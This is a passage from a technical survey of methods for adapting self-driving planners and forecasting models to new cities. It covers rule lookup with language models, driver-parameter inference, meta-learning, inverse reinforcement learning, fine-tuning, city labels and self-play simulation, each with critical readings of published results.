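When tests show that a system drives worse in a new city, the team can adapt it with anything from the text of the traffic code to recordings from every city it serves. In the merging example, only the share of drivers who yield had changed. If a planner stores that share as a number, an engineer can replace 95% with 80% after about a hundred observed encounters. A neural network has no such number, so the team has to train it further or give it extra inputs. Methods that use more local data can correct almost any error, rather than only a few kinds, but they can also damage behaviour that was right before.

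### Reading the traffic code

A traffic code takes almost no effort to collect. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called LLaDA that adapts a car's plan by looking up the local rules. Its inputs are the current plan, the local driver's handbook, and descriptions of the scene and of anything unexpected, all as text. The language model GPT-4 reduces the plan and the unexpected event to one or two keywords. A search finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 rewrites the plan to fit those paragraphs. If a car plans to turn right on red in New York and another driver honks, LLaDA finds the rule against such turns and cancels the manoeuvre.

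Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and tested it in Boston. In open-loop tests, LLaDA's advice improved the planner only slightly, lowering the average displacement error from 0.63 to 0.62 m and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. They also asked 24 people to judge LLaDA's advice in eight situations, and about 70% of the responses rated it as strictly following local law. LLaDA never gave dangerous advice in 50 examples each of four routine hazards, such as red lights and crossing pedestrians, though 50 examples without an error can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%. It was also too slow to run in closed loop.

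Even today's much-improved language models can't find the Pittsburgh left in a handbook that leaves it out. A model may have learned the custom from other text, but it still won't have the number of drivers who follow it at a given junction, which the planner needs.

A map is another source of local data that is easy to obtain. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses the new city's map to adapt a driving policy in simulation, without local recordings of human driving.

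### Inferring habits from two seconds of motion

AdaptiveDriver, the planner that Vasudevan and colleagues built on their fitted IDM parameters, adapts while the car is driving. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The planner searches the lane map for a route towards the goal.
2. It generates candidate plans along that route, with different target speeds and sideways offsets.
3. A neural network called BehaviorNet takes the last two seconds of motion of all nearby road users, plus the lanes within 100 m, and selects one of 16 sets of IDM parameters.
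4. For each candidate plan, the planner simulates how the other cars would react if they drove with those parameters.
5. It scores the simulated outcomes for rule-following, progress and comfort, and carries out the best plan.

The design extends PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that lost about half its score in the new cities of *Shift & Drift*. PDM-Closed also simulates and scores candidate plans, but its simulated cars keep a constant speed whatever the planner does, so it can't predict that a driver will brake to let the car in. Simulating reactions adds only 17 milliseconds to PDM-Closed's 232 milliseconds.

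AdaptiveDriver scored 78.87 on nuPlan's hard test set with reactive traffic, compared with 75.18 for PDM-Closed and 76.82 for the best earlier planner. Its lead over PDM-Closed was larger with replayed traffic, 73.25 to 65.07. Replayed cars cannot react, so that lead may come from better forecasts of what real drivers did.

Vasudevan and colleagues also trained BehaviorNet on three cities and tested the planner in the fourth, using a smaller set of 560 recordings. These are the scores with reactive traffic.

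| Test city | PDM-Closed | AdaptiveDriver, city left out of training | AdaptiveDriver, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 90.59 | 92.02 | 92.42 |
| Boston | 94.45 | 96.23 | 96.44 |
| Singapore | 94.15 | 95.12 | 95.20 |
| Las Vegas | 95.21 | 97.21 | 97.25 |

Leaving a city out of training lowered the score by at most 0.40 points, and AdaptiveDriver kept most of its lead over PDM-Closed. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* calls this generalisation modest and objects that AdaptiveDriver still needs recordings from the new city to calibrate its simulated drivers. The version with one set of parameters per city does need those recordings, but the version in the table ran in each left-out city without them.

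A more serious objection is that nuPlan's reactive cars use the same fixed IDM settings in every city, so moving to a new city changes the roads and traffic but barely changes how the other cars drive. The small losses in the table therefore can't show that AdaptiveDriver copes with unfamiliar drivers.

The same limitation helps to explain why the gain over PDM-Closed is modest. Vasudevan and colleagues replaced BehaviorNet's choice with the parameters that best fitted each recording. Even with this near-perfect knowledge, the average score rose only from 95.35 to 95.47. More accurate inference therefore helps little on this benchmark, where the cars that react to the planner don't drive with the inferred parameters.

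The IDM also limits what the planner can represent. Its drivers never change lanes, and they sometimes stop behind a parked car as if it were about to move. AdaptiveDriver gives every driver in a scene the same parameters, so it cannot model a patient driver in one lane and a hurried one in the next. Two seconds of observation may also be too short. Watching a car wait at a red light for two seconds does not show whether its driver will turn left as soon as the light changes.

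### Updating only the last layer

With a few hundred local observations, a team can start to change the forecasting network itself. Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, developed an early way to do this by changing only a small part of it. Most of the network turns a scene $x$ into a matrix of features $\Phi(x)$, and the last layer combines them with weights $w$ to predict the next movement $y$:

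$$y=\Phi(x)\,w+\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random variation with covariance $\Sigma$. In an ordinary network, $w$ is fixed after training. Ivanovic and colleagues instead keep a best estimate $\bar w$ and a covariance $S$ that records how uncertain it is. After each observed movement, Bayesian regression updates both:

$$K=S\Phi^\top\left(\Phi S\Phi^\top+\Sigma\right)^{-1},\qquad \bar w\leftarrow\bar w+K\,(y-\Phi\bar w),\qquad S\leftarrow S-K\Phi S$$

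The correction is the prediction error multiplied by $K$. $K$ is large when the old estimate is uncertain and small when individual movements are erratic.

Consider a simplified case with one weight and invented numbers. Suppose that drivers in earlier cities decelerated at 1.5 m/s² on average for a merging car, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² between cities and 1.0 m/s² between individual encounters. Then $K$ is $0.25/(0.25+1)=0.2$. If the first local driver decelerates at only 0.5 m/s², the estimate falls only slightly, to 1.3 m/s². After ten local drivers who average 0.5 m/s², it is about 0.79 m/s², because the local data now outweigh the data from earlier cities.

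Ivanovic and colleagues run these updates repeatedly during the original training and adjust the rest of the network to make them work well. This approach, called meta-learning, teaches the network features that make later adaptation quick. A team can then run the updates on a small local dataset before deployment, or the car can run them on each road user it observes.

Ivanovic and colleagues took a forecasting model trained on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore, and adapted it to Lyft's recordings from Palo Alto, California. After 200 local samples, updating only the last layer gave better forecasts than fine-tuning the whole network. Making 100 last-layer updates and then switching to ordinary fine-tuning improved the forecasts further. When the model was updated continuously as new traffic data arrived, fine-tuning the whole network was slightly more accurate than updating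 the last layer, but too slow to run in real time.

Much of this improvement probably came from adjusting to differences in the data rather than in how people drive. nuScenes has two samples a second and Lyft's dataset has ten, and the two label lanes differently. In one example, the model's forecasts overshot at first because of the different sampling rate, but the model corrected them after half a second of observation. A team would need to match the data formats before it could tell how quickly the method learns local driving habits.

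The updates also use only the prediction error at the next time step, and the model predicts that step with a single bell curve. This works better for gradual differences in driving, such as gentler braking, than for a choice between going and waiting.

### Inferring what drivers in another country value

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what people do to the rewards that would explain it. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies it to moves between Germany, China and the United States. The method gives each possible action $a$ in situation $s$ a value

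$$Q(s,a)=\Psi(s,a)^\top w$$

The neural network $\Psi$ outputs twelve numbers that summarise what tends to follow from the action, and $w$ holds the weight that local drivers put on each. The researchers set all twelve weights to one and trained $\Psi$ on German motorway recordings. They then froze $\Psi$ and refitted only $w$, using 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data. A small sample can be enough because only the twelve weights have to be estimated.

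One comparison used time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet at their current speeds. Without adaptation, the German model's distribution of these times was off by 5.5 seconds in China and 5.3 in the United States. Refitting the weights reduced the errors to 1.8 and 0.42 seconds. A network trained from scratch on 80% of the local data had errors of 2.4 and 3.4 seconds.

This is weaker evidence than it seems for the study's headline figure, a 98.67% reduction in data. The network trained from scratch had a different design, so the comparison mixes the benefit of the German data with the benefit of a better model. Training the same design on the small local sample alone would separate the two. Some of the results also look like copying errors. For both countries, the study reports identical squared errors for forward speed and forward acceleration, and also for sideways speed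 and sideways acceleration, although these are different quantities in different units.

The twelve weights may reflect congestion as well as differences between drivers, because German vehicles mostly travelled at 15 to 45 m/s, while those in the other two countries travelled at 0 to 25 m/s. All the recordings come from highways and the inputs don't include who has priority, so the method might learn how closely people follow in another country but cannot learn who goes first at a junction.

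### Training on the model's own labels

Self-training uses unlabeled local recordings. The model makes predictions on them, and the team trains it on the predictions that look most reliable. *STraj* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea from image recognition to forecasting.

The method first trains a model on the old city while hiding some of the road users and lane segments, so that the model relies less on any particular layout. The model then predicts a path for each road user in the new city. After every pass through the data, the method compares the new path with earlier predictions for the same road user. If two of these paths point in similar directions and at least one has high confidence, the more confident path becomes the training label. Paths that agree more closely get more weight in training. The method also trains the model to represent similar manoeuvres similarly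 in both cities.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on moves between Miami and Pittsburgh, with two forecasting models. The figures below are the average error, in metres, of each model's most likely path over three seconds.

| Move | Model | No adaptation | STraj | Trained on true local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami to Pittsburgh | LaneGCN | 2.32 | 1.96 | 1.50 |
| Miami to Pittsburgh | HPNet | 2.05 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
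| Pittsburgh to Miami | LaneGCN | 2.68 | 2.89 | 1.72 |
| Pittsburgh to Miami | HPNet | 2.74 | 2.56 | 1.64 |

When the models were moved to Pittsburgh, STraj closed 44% of the gap between LaneGCN and a locally trained model, and 77% of the gap for HPNet. In the other direction, STraj made LaneGCN worse by this measure, although the error of the closest of its six predicted paths fell from 2.08 to 1.41 m. A planner that relies on the most likely path would not have benefited.

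Self-training can reinforce a model's errors when local drivers behave differently. A model trained in a city where left-turning drivers wait would confidently and consistently predict that the car opposite will wait in Pittsburgh too. The method would accept that prediction as a label, and training on it would make the model more confident. STraj's test of agreement also depends mainly on direction and largely ignores distance, so it is poorly suited to catching errors in predicted speed. STraj probably helps most with unfamiliar road layouts.

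A car often records the motion that its model has to predict. If it tracks another vehicle for five seconds, it has both the two seconds the model needs as input and the three seconds it must predict. Self-training therefore saves money only if the automatic tracks are too poor to use without human correction.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

With thousands of local recordings, a team can fine-tune the whole network. Any weight can change, so the network can in principle learn any local habit in the recordings. But training on local data alone doesn't penalize the network for losing what it learned elsewhere, so its performance in the old region can collapse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

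*LoRD* tests two ways to limit it. The simpler is to mix recordings from the old region into the new training data. The other adds a small component, the low-rank residual decoder that gives the method its name. If $z$ is the network's internal description of the scene and $y$ its original output, the adapted output is

$$\hat y = y + BAz$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are narrow, so they contain few numbers. A full matrix from 256 inputs to 256 outputs has 65,536 entries, but two matrices connected by four intermediate values have 2,048 in total. The added term is zero at first, so training starts from the old behaviour. In a structured planner, which scores candidate plans with a cost function, the term can adjust the costs instead of the path.

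The researchers trained a model on six German highway sites and adapted it to a seventh. The table gives the error in metres after four seconds, for the closest of several joint predictions. The old-site figures come from the published averages over the old and new sites.

| Training | New site | Old sites |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Fine-tuning on new data | 2.12 | 2.90 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRD on new data | 2.11 | 2.61 |
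| Fine-tuning on mixed data | 2.08 | 2.22 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRD on mixed data | 2.07 | 1.95 |

Plain fine-tuning made the model about 50% worse at the old sites. Mixing in old data prevented most of this damage without making the model worse at the new site, and adding LoRD prevented the rest. LoRD alone helped less, perhaps because the researchers still allowed all the original weights to change.

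Closed-loop driving was harder to improve. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a planner on nuPlan data from Boston and Pittsburgh, then fine-tuned it on about 33,000 samples from Singapore. Fine-tuning reduced its open-loop displacement error in Singapore by 24%, from 3.32 to 2.53 m, but its closed-loop score there, with replayed traffic, worsened from 0.740 to 0.667 out of 1. A team that checked only the open-loop error would have missed this decline.

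The researchers suggest that the Singapore recordings were too easy. They contain fewer road users, lower speeds and larger distances, so the network can predict a human driver's path quite well by extending the car's recent motion and ignoring other road users. In one simulated drive, the fine-tuned planner hit a slow car ahead.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) traces a similar fault to one input, the car's acceleration. When a human driver starts to brake, the recorded acceleration immediately turns negative. A network trained to copy the driver can use that number as its cue to slow down and ignore whatever the driver was braking for. When the network is driving, the cue never comes, because the car brakes only if the network outputs a braking command. The researchers exposed the problem by changing the acceleration input while keeping the camera images the same. To fix it, they set the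 acceleration to zero in half the training samples and added noise to the rest. They also calculated the car's state from past positions only.

The LoRD researchers made similar changes, hiding the car's history in some training samples and adding rewards for progress and for avoiding collisions. In Singapore, the unadapted planner scored 0.740 with replayed traffic and 0.705 with reactive traffic. With the changes, plain fine-tuning scored 0.703 and 0.702, while LoRD scored 0.759 and 0.764. The paper's main reported gain of 9.93% compares LoRD with the original fine-tuning in reactive traffic, although the text labels it as the non-reactive score. LoRD improved on the unadapted planner by 8% in reactive traffic and by under 3% in replayed traffic, and each score comes from only 80 scenarios.

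Fine-tuning on a small amount of local data can work better than choosing among versions already trained for other regions. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *To Route or to Adapt?* They moved a planner with a separate add-on for each of four sites to three new sites in Japan. None of eight selection methods did better on average than always using the add-on from the nearest site, and choosing the best of the four for each scene with hindsight reduced the error by only 0.9 m. Fine-tuning on 20 local scenes and 200 old ones reduced the average error from 12.4 to 6.9 m.

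Each of those distances is the furthest that the planned path strays sideways from the line of its starting lane, so the measure penalizes correct turns and gives a parked car a perfect score. Two other adaptation methods in the study achieved low values with useless plans that either hardly moved the car or largely ignored the scene. On nuPlan, the researchers' fine-tuning again improved open-loop results in new cities but made closed-loop driving worse. The 20 scenes supplied maps and routes but no recorded human driving for the planner to copy. Such a small sample may be enough to adapt to new roads, but the experiment gives no reason to think it is enough to adapt to new drivers.

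### One model with a city label

A team can train one model on data from all its cities, with the city's name as an input, instead of adapting the model to one city after another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, did this with 245,000 training samples from eleven cities. Their model, AnyD, converts the city label into weights that strengthen or weaken 512 features of the camera image, so the same view of a junction can lead to different plans in Pittsburgh and Singapore. Because the model trains on all the cities together, learning to drive in one needn't make it worse at driving in another.

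The average error over the next 2.5 seconds was 1.16 m without the label and 1.05 m for the full method. Adding the label as just another input reduced the error only to 1.14 m. The rest of the gain came from how the network combined the label with the image, and from extra training objectives that made it distinguish between cities and between manoeuvres. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, where Zhu and colleagues varied the side of the road and the behaviour of other drivers between towns, AnyD had a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for the baseline. The baseline was an older planner with a different design, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

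Zhu and colleagues name the Pittsburgh left as a motivation and show an example in which AnyD yields to a driver making one, but they don't report how often it does so. AnyD's average error in Pittsburgh was 1.12 m, slightly worse than the 1.09 m of one of the older planners, which had no city label. The label may also carry information unrelated to driving customs, because the recordings came from three companies' datasets and the city also identifies which cameras were used.

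A model can learn what a city label means only from training data that include that city. The method therefore suits a company that already has recordings from every city where it operates, but it does not help when the company first enters a new one.

### What supervised miles show

Ivanovic and colleagues wrote in 2022 that companies expanded by collecting and annotating large amounts of data from each new location. Waymo's approach in Pittsburgh still starts with many hundreds of thousands of miles of local test driving. Data from these miles could support any of the adaptation methods above, but readers can't tell from a mileage figure which methods a company uses, or whether it changed its software for local drivers.

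This much driving is plenty to measure a common habit. Suppose a car meets a driver waiting to turn left across its path once every 50 miles. In 500,000 miles it would have 10,000 such encounters, far more than the roughly 340 needed in the merging example. The company still has to count the encounters and record what the other driver did in each.

The same distance provides much less evidence about rare, serious crashes. If none occurs in 500,000 miles, the true rate could be as high as one in about 167,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Even that calculation assumes that the software stayed the same throughout and that nobody intervened. In supervised testing, the safety driver takes over when a situation looks dangerous, so the company has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, usually in simulation. The simulation depends on an assumption about how the other driver would have reacted.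 If that assumption is based on drivers from the old city, the company may wrongly conclude that the other driver would have braked.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what has changed and how much data the team has. Before training, the team should set aside some local recordings for the final check, preferably from junctions it won't use in training.

| Local data available | Size and kind of shift | Method | Check before release |
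|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic code only | Small: a few written rules differ | Look up the rules and change the plan, as LLaDA does | Run a scenario for every changed rule, then measure unwritten customs with a safety driver |
| A few seconds of nearby motion | Small: familiar habits in a different mix | Infer driver parameters and simulate reactions, as AdaptiveDriver does | Test in closed loop with simulated drivers fitted to local recordings |
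| A few hundred observed movements | Moderate: people brake or accelerate differently | Update the last layer | Compare predicted probabilities with what local drivers did |
| A small sample of highway driving from another country | Moderate: different speeds and following distances | Refit the weights by inverse reinforcement learning | Compare with local drivers at the same traffic density |
| Many recordings without reliable tracks | Moderate: mainly new road layouts | Self-training | Correct a sample by hand, including every manoeuvre with a known local custom |
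| Thousands of tracked recordings, plus the old data | Large: new customs at junctions | Fine-tune on mixed data, with a small added component | Test in closed loop in both regions, and change the acceleration input while keeping the images fixed |
| Recordings from every city served | Large: several regions with conflicting customs | Train one model with a city label | Swap the labels and confirm that only the decisions that should differ change |

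## Training against many kinds of drivers in simulation

Most of the adaptation methods above need recordings from the new city. The alternative is to first train the system in simulation among drivers who behave in many different ways, so that drivers in a new city are less likely to behave in ways it hasn't encountered. Replayed recordings and IDM cars are too limited for this, so several research groups let the simulated drivers learn as well.

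### How self-play works

In self-play, the policy in training also controls the other road users, so it learns to drive among copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this on a very large scale with Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The simulator places up to 150 road users at random positions on a map and gives each one a destination.
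2. Each road user observes the nearby road and the position, heading, speed and size of its neighbours, but not where they are going.
3. One neural network chooses an action for every road user, from 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.
4. Each road user receives its own reward for reaching its goals, and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh driving.
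5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and everyone drives with the updated network.

At first the cars crash and drive off the road. As the network improves, the traffic around each car improves too, and harder situations arise without anyone designing them. In the earlier notation, the policy itself now determines $q$, the probability of what others will do, so $q$ changes with every update.

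Gigaflow ran 38,400 of these worlds in parallel. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. Because most driving is uneventful, the algorithm discarded about 80% of the experience and trained on the moments when an action made a clear difference.

### Varying goals and aggressiveness

If every copy had the same goals, the network would train against only one style of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each road user randomly chosen reward weights. The weight on avoiding collisions ranged from 0 to 3, and the weight on stopping at red lights from 0 to 1. The weight on following the lane direction varied a hundredfold, so a few drivers would go against the traffic. The network received the weights of the road user it was controlling, so it could drive cautiously for one and aggressively for another.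 It didn't receive anyone else's weights, so it had to cope with neighbours with unknown driving styles.

The simulator also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The network learned from the experience of the road users around the erratic drivers, but not from the erratic drivers' own experience. The aim was to train a defensive driver that stays safe without relying on other people to cooperate.

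The policy trained only on altered versions of eight synthetic maps, some mirrored, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. It still did well on benchmarks it had never trained on. With reactive traffic in nuPlan's four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. In 44,097 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five of them.

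These results show that the policy can handle new roads, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle new drivers. In both benchmarks, versions of the IDM controlled the other cars' speed, although the paper describes the recorded scenarios as taking place among human drivers. On a test of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded human behaviour, the policy scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the human recordings themselves and 0.50 for a policy that never moves.

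In one test, the paper's simulated cars averaged 3 million km between incidents, whereas American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 km. For that test, the researchers gave every car the same policy with cautious settings, removed the random disturbances and let the cars make decisions more often. The figure therefore measures how rarely cars running the same cautious policy hit each other.

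Self-play may not be the main source of the gains either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a policy that controls one car with self-play, in which the same policy also controls up to ten surrounding vehicles. Self-play had no consistent advantage across six closed-loop tests, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

### Random settings do not guarantee varied behaviour

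In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to repeat Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. They also checked whether random reward weights produced different drivers.

Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) made up a tenth of the population. About 19% of pairs included at least one of these drivers, but those pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. The weight on staying on the road had much less effect. Drivers with very low weights left the road more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference.

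A team that wants simulated drivers to yield between 80% and 95% of the time therefore has to test the trained drivers in staged merges, count how often they yield, and compare the result with measurements from real cities, because choosing a range of weights doesn't guarantee that behaviour. The drivers' physical abilities matter too. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all move according to the same vehicle model, and trains each type with its own movement rules and rewards.

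### Conventions that people do not share

Cars trained by self-play can cooperate perfectly with one another and still fail with people. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, two copies of an agent settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would do much better with the tenth lever, which stands out because its value is different. Self-play doesn't teach agents to choose it, because two copies can always match on one of the nine.

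Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this with people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and prepare and serve soup. Agents trained by self-play scored well with copies of themselves but much lower with human partners. An agent trained with a model that imitated human play did better with people.

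Later work found that a varied set of partners can also help. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained several self-play agents from different random starting points and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of them. It worked better with people than either an ordinary self-play agent or one trained with a model cloned from human play. Its training partners differed in both habits and skill, so it could not rely on one convention or on having a competent partner.

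The equivalent on the road is who goes first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 conflicts in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The same policy drove both cars and they never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one case. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning the rule human drivers use. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, but the side-road car might pull out and rely on that driver to brake.

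Sisask and colleagues had set no penalty for crossing these lines, partly because they could not find a general way to compute whether a car had yielded. They conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In tests in CARLA, the policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane to pass a vehicle and met another car coming towards it. Both cars stopped, and neither made way. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on far less driving, so more training might remove some of these faults. But more training among copies would not necessarily produce the human rule, because the copies already avoid collisions without it.

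### Keeping the policy close to human driving

One remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from human behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a policy $\tau$ by behaviour cloning on a small sample of human driving. They freeze it and then train the driving policy $\pi$ by self-play, adding this penalty in each situation $o$ that the policy encounters:

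$$\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\bigr)=\lambda\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the cloned policy brakes with probability 0.9 and otherwise continues. The divergence is zero if the new policy does the same, 0.37 if it brakes 50% of the time, 1.8 at 10% and 3.8 at 1%. The policy can depart from human habits where the reward justifies it, but the penalty is large if it almost never does what people usually do.

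Cornelisse and colleagues used a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They tested the policies among copies of themselves and among human drivers replayed from Waymo's recordings. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios with each outcome.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed humans | At-fault collisions among replayed humans | Off-road among replayed humans |
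|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the car left the road about twice as often as it did without human data. More data barely reduced at-fault collisions further. A policy trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%.

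The human driving used for training and the replayed drivers in the test came from the same dataset. The experiment therefore shows that a small sample can bring self-play closer to the population the sample came from, but not that the policy will suit a different population. A team could record half an hour of driving in each new city, but that covers only about 10 miles. If a car meets a driver waiting to turn left across its path once every 50 miles, as assumed earlier, most half-hour samples would contain no such driver.

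Researchers disagree about how closely to tie a policy to human data. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as its reference, because policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation penalties stop self-play from exploring beyond recorded behaviour. Both concerns matter when a car moves to a new city, where a policy trained without human data may follow conventions that nobody there uses, and one trained with it may keep the conventions of the city where the data was recorded.

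### NOMAD: practising on the new city's map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* applies this kind of anchored self-play to a change of city. Its method, NOMAD, starts with a policy $\pi^0$ cloned from human driving in the old city, such as Boston. It then generates traffic scenes from the lane map of the new city, such as Singapore, by placing cars on the lanes and giving each a speed based on the speed limit and a goal further along the road. Copies of the policy drive all the moving cars. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, with a penalty of 0.75 for a collision and another for leaving the road.

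Training maximises

$$J(\theta)=J_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^0(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)\bigr)\right]$$

where $J_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the objective of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $H$ is the number of steps in a scene. The second term is the average divergence from the Boston policy over the scene. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.08. Larger values made the driving more like the human recordings but lowered the success rate.

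NOMAD never copies Singapore drivers, but the researchers did use Singapore recordings to estimate traffic density. Their maps also lacked speed limits, so they used the highest starting speed recorded on each stretch of road as its limit. A company could get traffic density and speed limits from other sources. Moderate errors in density hardly affected the results, though large ones clearly did.

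The tests started from scenes recorded in Singapore. The realism score compares the simulated motion with that of local drivers.

| Policy | Reached its goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Boston, no adaptation | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Cloned in Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, from Boston | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |

The range for NOMAD covers versions saved at different points in training, among which higher success comes with lower realism. Self-play from scratch on the Singapore map, without the Boston policy, reached about 99% success but scored only 0.65 to 0.70 for realism. The Boston policy therefore helped keep the driving human-like, even though it came from a different city.

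### What NOMAD's results show

Even in its home city of Boston, the unadapted policy reached its goal in only 55.8% of scenes. Its success rate was about 14 percentage points lower in Singapore, but NOMAD raised it by 45 to 52 points. Much of the gain must therefore have come from making the policy a better driver in general. The map still mattered, because the same self-play training in Boston improved performance in Singapore much less.

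A breakdown of the failures shows what NOMAD fixed. The figures are percentages of all attempts.

| Move and policy | All failures | Off-road only | Collision only | Both | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore, unadapted | 57.7 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 20.5 |
| Boston to Singapore, NOMAD | 7.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Singapore to Boston, unadapted | 63.3 | 18.8 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 33.3 |
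| Singapore to Boston, NOMAD | 13.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 9.7 |

In the move to Singapore, about 93% of the improvement came from fewer cars leaving the road or running out of time without hitting anyone. Failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, a large relative reduction but a small part of the total improvement. The table may also undercount collisions, because the simulator lets cars continue after a crash. A car that hits another could still count as a success if it gets within 2 m of its goal in nine seconds.

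The training scenes also gave the cars little practice in dealing with one another. The median scene had four vehicles. The median distance from a vehicle to its nearest neighbour was 124 m, and the median distance to its goal was 42 m. At these distances, two cars driving straight towards each other would both reach their goals and vanish from the simulation while still 40 m apart. Some scenes were busier, but in a typical one a car learned to follow Singapore's roads without learning to negotiate with other drivers.

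In the main test, copies of the policy drove every moving vehicle, so the test didn't measure how NOMAD deals with Singapore's drivers. In one of two further tests described in an appendix, the other cars replayed recorded human driving. NOMAD's success rate fell, though it remained far above the unadapted policy's. The researchers attribute the fall to the loss of shared conventions, because a merge that depends on the other car's cooperation can fail when that car doesn't respond. But the test can't show how much of the fall came from local driving habits and how much from the limits of replay.

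The other test paired policies from five separate training runs. Success hardly changed, so the policies weren't relying on conventions specific to a single run. But all five runs started from the same Boston policy and stayed close to it, which is probably why they worked well together.

The paper lists local driving culture and social conventions among the things a map does not capture. For example, nothing in a lane map would lead cars trained to imitate Boston drivers to adopt the Pittsburgh left, and the KL penalty would discourage it. NOMAD looks useful for learning a new city's roads before a team has driven there, but the team still has to measure how people drive.

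### Training for the average or the worst case

Once a team has a range of simulated drivers, it must decide what to optimise. Let $V(\pi,p)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ when a share $p$ of drivers yield. Average-case training seeks the policy with the highest mean reward over the whole range, and worst-case training seeks the one whose lowest reward is highest:

$$\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[V(\pi,p)\bigr]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\pi\,\min_p\,V(\pi,p)$$

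Gigaflow draws drivers from fixed ranges and maximises average reward, so a type of driver that makes up 1% of encounters has little influence on the policy unless mistakes with that type reduce the reward sharply. In competitive games, developers sometimes approximate optimising for the worst case by training opponents specifically to beat the policy.

In the merging example, pushing in is worth $11p-10$, where $p$ is the yielding rate, and waiting is worth −0.2. If $p could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, the worst case for pushing in is −1.2, so a policy chosen for the worst case always waits. Where 95% of drivers yield, waiting earns 0.65 less per merge than pushing in. The table shows how the decision depends on the range if every rate within it is equally likely.

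| Range of yielding rates | Best for the average | Best for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 80–95% | wait | wait |
| 80–99% | push in | wait |
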